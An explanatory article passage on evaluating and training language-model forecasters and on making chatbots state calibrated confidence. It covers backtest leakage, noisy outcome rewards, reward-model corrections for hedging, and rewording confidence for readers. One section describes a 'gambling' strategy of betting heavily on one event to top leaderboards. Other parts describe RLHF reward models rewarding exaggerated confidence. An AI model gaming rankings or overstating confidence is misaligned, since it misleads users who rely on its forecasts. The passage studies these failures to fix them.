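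Testing a model on old questions gives immediate results, but the model may already know the answers or be able to work them out. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not be known until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Search engines can also reveal later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "Wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the results gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous later.

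The reward from a single outcome is also noisy. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, points out that a model that gives a fair die a one-in-six chance of landing on 6 will sometimes get a worse reward than one that was certain of a 6. The noise averages out over many questions, but slowly. Levy trained a small model to estimate probabilities using simulated yes-or-no outcomes. In one run it learned nearly as well as a model trained with the true probabilities, but in another it learned little more than how to format its answers.

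Levy therefore used Polymarket's prices as the right answers, assuming they were close to the true probabilities. After training on 512 questions, a model with 1.5 billion parameters matched market prices more closely than the much larger Claude Sonnet 3.5. This method can be used before an event has happened, but it teaches a model to imitate the market, including its mistakes. Levy thought noise explained the weaker results of other researchers who trained models on outcomes at about the same time. Later gains by Turtel and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues suggest that more questions or larger models can make the noise manageable.

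### Gambling for first place

Training on the average of a proper score does not reward a model for gambling, but developers also compare their models on public rankings. Paleka and colleagues warn that a forecaster can improve its chance of ranking first by betting everything on one major event.

Suppose a test has 100 questions about the year after an evenly matched election. Each event has a 90 per cent chance if one candidate wins and a 10 per cent chance if the other does. An honest forecaster says 50 per cent every time and scores 0.25. A gambler picks a winner and says 90 per cent every time:

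| | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Honest forecaster, whoever wins | 0.25 |
| Gambler who picked the right candidate | 0.09 |
| Gambler who picked the wrong candidate | 0.73 |
| Gambler, averaged over both results | 0.41 |

The gambler scores much worse on average but has an even chance of beating the honest forecaster. If ten developers enter gamblers and five back each candidate, five gamblers should finish ahead of the honest forecaster whoever wins. Users who then adopt the top-ranked model will get an overconfident one.

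Some human contestants already choose answers to maximise their chance of winning rather than the chance that each answer is right. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest who did this. It is less clear whether AI developers do it, and a model could also end up with a lucky bias that nobody intended.

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. A gambler with an even chance of coming out ahead in each of three periods would do so in all three only one time in eight. The periods also have to start on different dates, so that the same election is not still undecided in each test.

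A ranking by average Brier score can also undervalue skill with rare events. In another of their examples, half of the questions are coin-flips and the other half concern events with a 5 per cent chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the coin-flips scores 0.125. One who has no special knowledge of the rare events but improves the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.10 and ranks higher. Someone who needs warnings of rare disasters should prefer the first forecaster.

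### Repairing the reward model

Much of what people ask chatbots has no answer that a developer could look up. Nobody can score advice about whether to change careers as right or wrong, for example, so developers still depend on ratings and on reward models trained on them, though they can correct the reward models.

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections that don't require known correct answers. The first retrains the reward model on pairs of answers that raters have already compared. The researchers attach high and low confidence scores to each answer, then train the model to reward high confidence on the answer the rater chose and low confidence on the one the rater rejected.

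The second leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from an answer, gets a reward r for what remains, and compares this with the running average of recent rewards, m. The chatbot then receives

r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5),

where s is its stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer's reward is one point above average, full confidence adds a point and zero confidence subtracts one. If it is one point below average, the effects are reversed.

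A model trained with ordinary RLHF had a calibration error of 0.17 on a set of common-sense questions. Retraining the reward model reduced this to 0.12, and adjusting the reward reduced it to 0.05. Accuracy stayed at 76 or 77 per cent. Scores on two tests of general chat ability rose or fell only slightly.

Both methods mostly taught the model to state lower confidence, and neither made it better at distinguishing which of these answers were right. When Leng and colleagues compared a right answer with a wrong one, the right one had the higher confidence about 58 per cent of the time after ordinary RLHF and 56 to 58 per cent of the time with the two methods. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

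A possible reason is that the second method's bonus rises or falls in a straight line with s, so a chatbot that expects its answer to be even slightly better than average does best by claiming full confidence. The linear score encourages exaggeration in the same way. Above-average answers can also be wrong, and often were on school mathematics problems that the model answered without showing its working, because it got only about a tenth of them right. On those problems, the second method reduced the calibration error only from 0.88 to 0.80.

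Fein and colleagues changed the reward model's internal workings instead. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers before giving it a score. They recorded these numbers for the same answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", and averaged the difference. This gave them a direction, p, that represents hedging. If h is the list of numbers for a new answer, they replaced it with

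h − a(p · h)p,

where a sets how much of the hedging signal to remove. At a = 1, the score no longer depends on that direction.

All five reward models then penalised hedges less. They still gave plain answers higher scores than hedged ones when they could identify the right answer, and did the reverse when they could not. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1 per cent.

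The method can also remove useful information. In another test, Fein and colleagues labelled answers as having low, medium or high confidence and measured how well the label that each reward model preferred matched whether it could pick out the right answer. They then removed the directions that represented the labels:

| Reward model | Correlation before | Half removed | Fully removed |
|---|---|---|---|
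| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Fully removing the preference for high confidence more than doubled the correlation for the two Skywork-Qwen models but cut it by more than half for the two models that had started out best. In those two, the preference was partly justified by their knowledge of the answer. A developer would have to tune the strength of the removal for each reward model, using questions with known answers.

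### Changing what raters see

Developers could also collect better ratings, for example by having different people rate accuracy and wording. The person checking accuracy would see "the regulator will approve the deal" without the "probably" or "certainly" that came with it, much as Leng and colleagues removed the confidence score before rewarding an answer. If the same person gave both ratings, liking the wording might still lead them to rate the accuracy higher.

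Giving raters an answer key would help them spot confident mistakes, but it could make exaggeration worse if they still chose between two answers at a time. Suppose two chatbots forecast like the two advisers with ten stocks, one always stating 70 per cent and the other 95. A careful rater who knows the outcome will choose the bolder answer whenever the call was right, because it came closer, and so will choose it 70 per cent of the time. A reward model that fits these choices will score the bolder answer higher by

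log(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85,

more than four times the gap of 0.20 that was enough to remove most hedges in the earlier illustration of RLHF. Each choice records who came closer but not by how much.

Raters could avoid this by judging several answers together and comparing average Brier scores. With ten unrelated questions, they would choose the cautious chatbot about 85 per cent of the time, as a client would with the two advisers. Counting how often each chatbot came closer would not help. But one verdict on ten answers gives the reward model less information about each answer than ten separate verdicts would.

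### From numbers to words

A chatbot trained to give calibrated numbers may still need to put them into words. A doctor may want a percentage for each possible diagnosis, while a patient may prefer one clear sentence about what is likely. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) separate calibration from wording in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. They first train a model to attach a confidence number to each sentence. A second model then rewrites the answer with hedges that match the numbers and suit the intended reader. A developer can change the style for a new audience without retraining the first model.

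The training mainly rewards the model for giving numbers that match how consistently it makes the same claim across repeated answers. It gives extra weight to answers where the model also correctly predicts how well its numbers will match. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, one 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.54 to 0.83 and stayed at 0.83 after the rewriting. GPT-5 scored 0.61, even with a prompt designed to help it.

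Consistency can be measured without an answer key, but a model that confidently repeats the same false claim every time will look faithful. Liu and colleagues therefore included smaller rewards for accuracy and for ordinary calibration.

People compared the rewritten answers with those of an earlier method on whether the hedges were varied, natural, helpful and suited to the context. They preferred the rewritten answers in 95 to 98 per cent of the comparisons. The earlier method tended to repeat the same phrases, especially in long answers, so it may have been easy to beat.

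Liu and colleagues used these criteria only to evaluate finished answers, but developers could also give them to the raters who produce preference data. Raters would then have a reason to reward a well-worded "probably" instead of treating it as a fault. They would still need to know whether the doubt was justified, because a hedge can be varied, natural and suited to its reader even when it qualifies the wrong claim.
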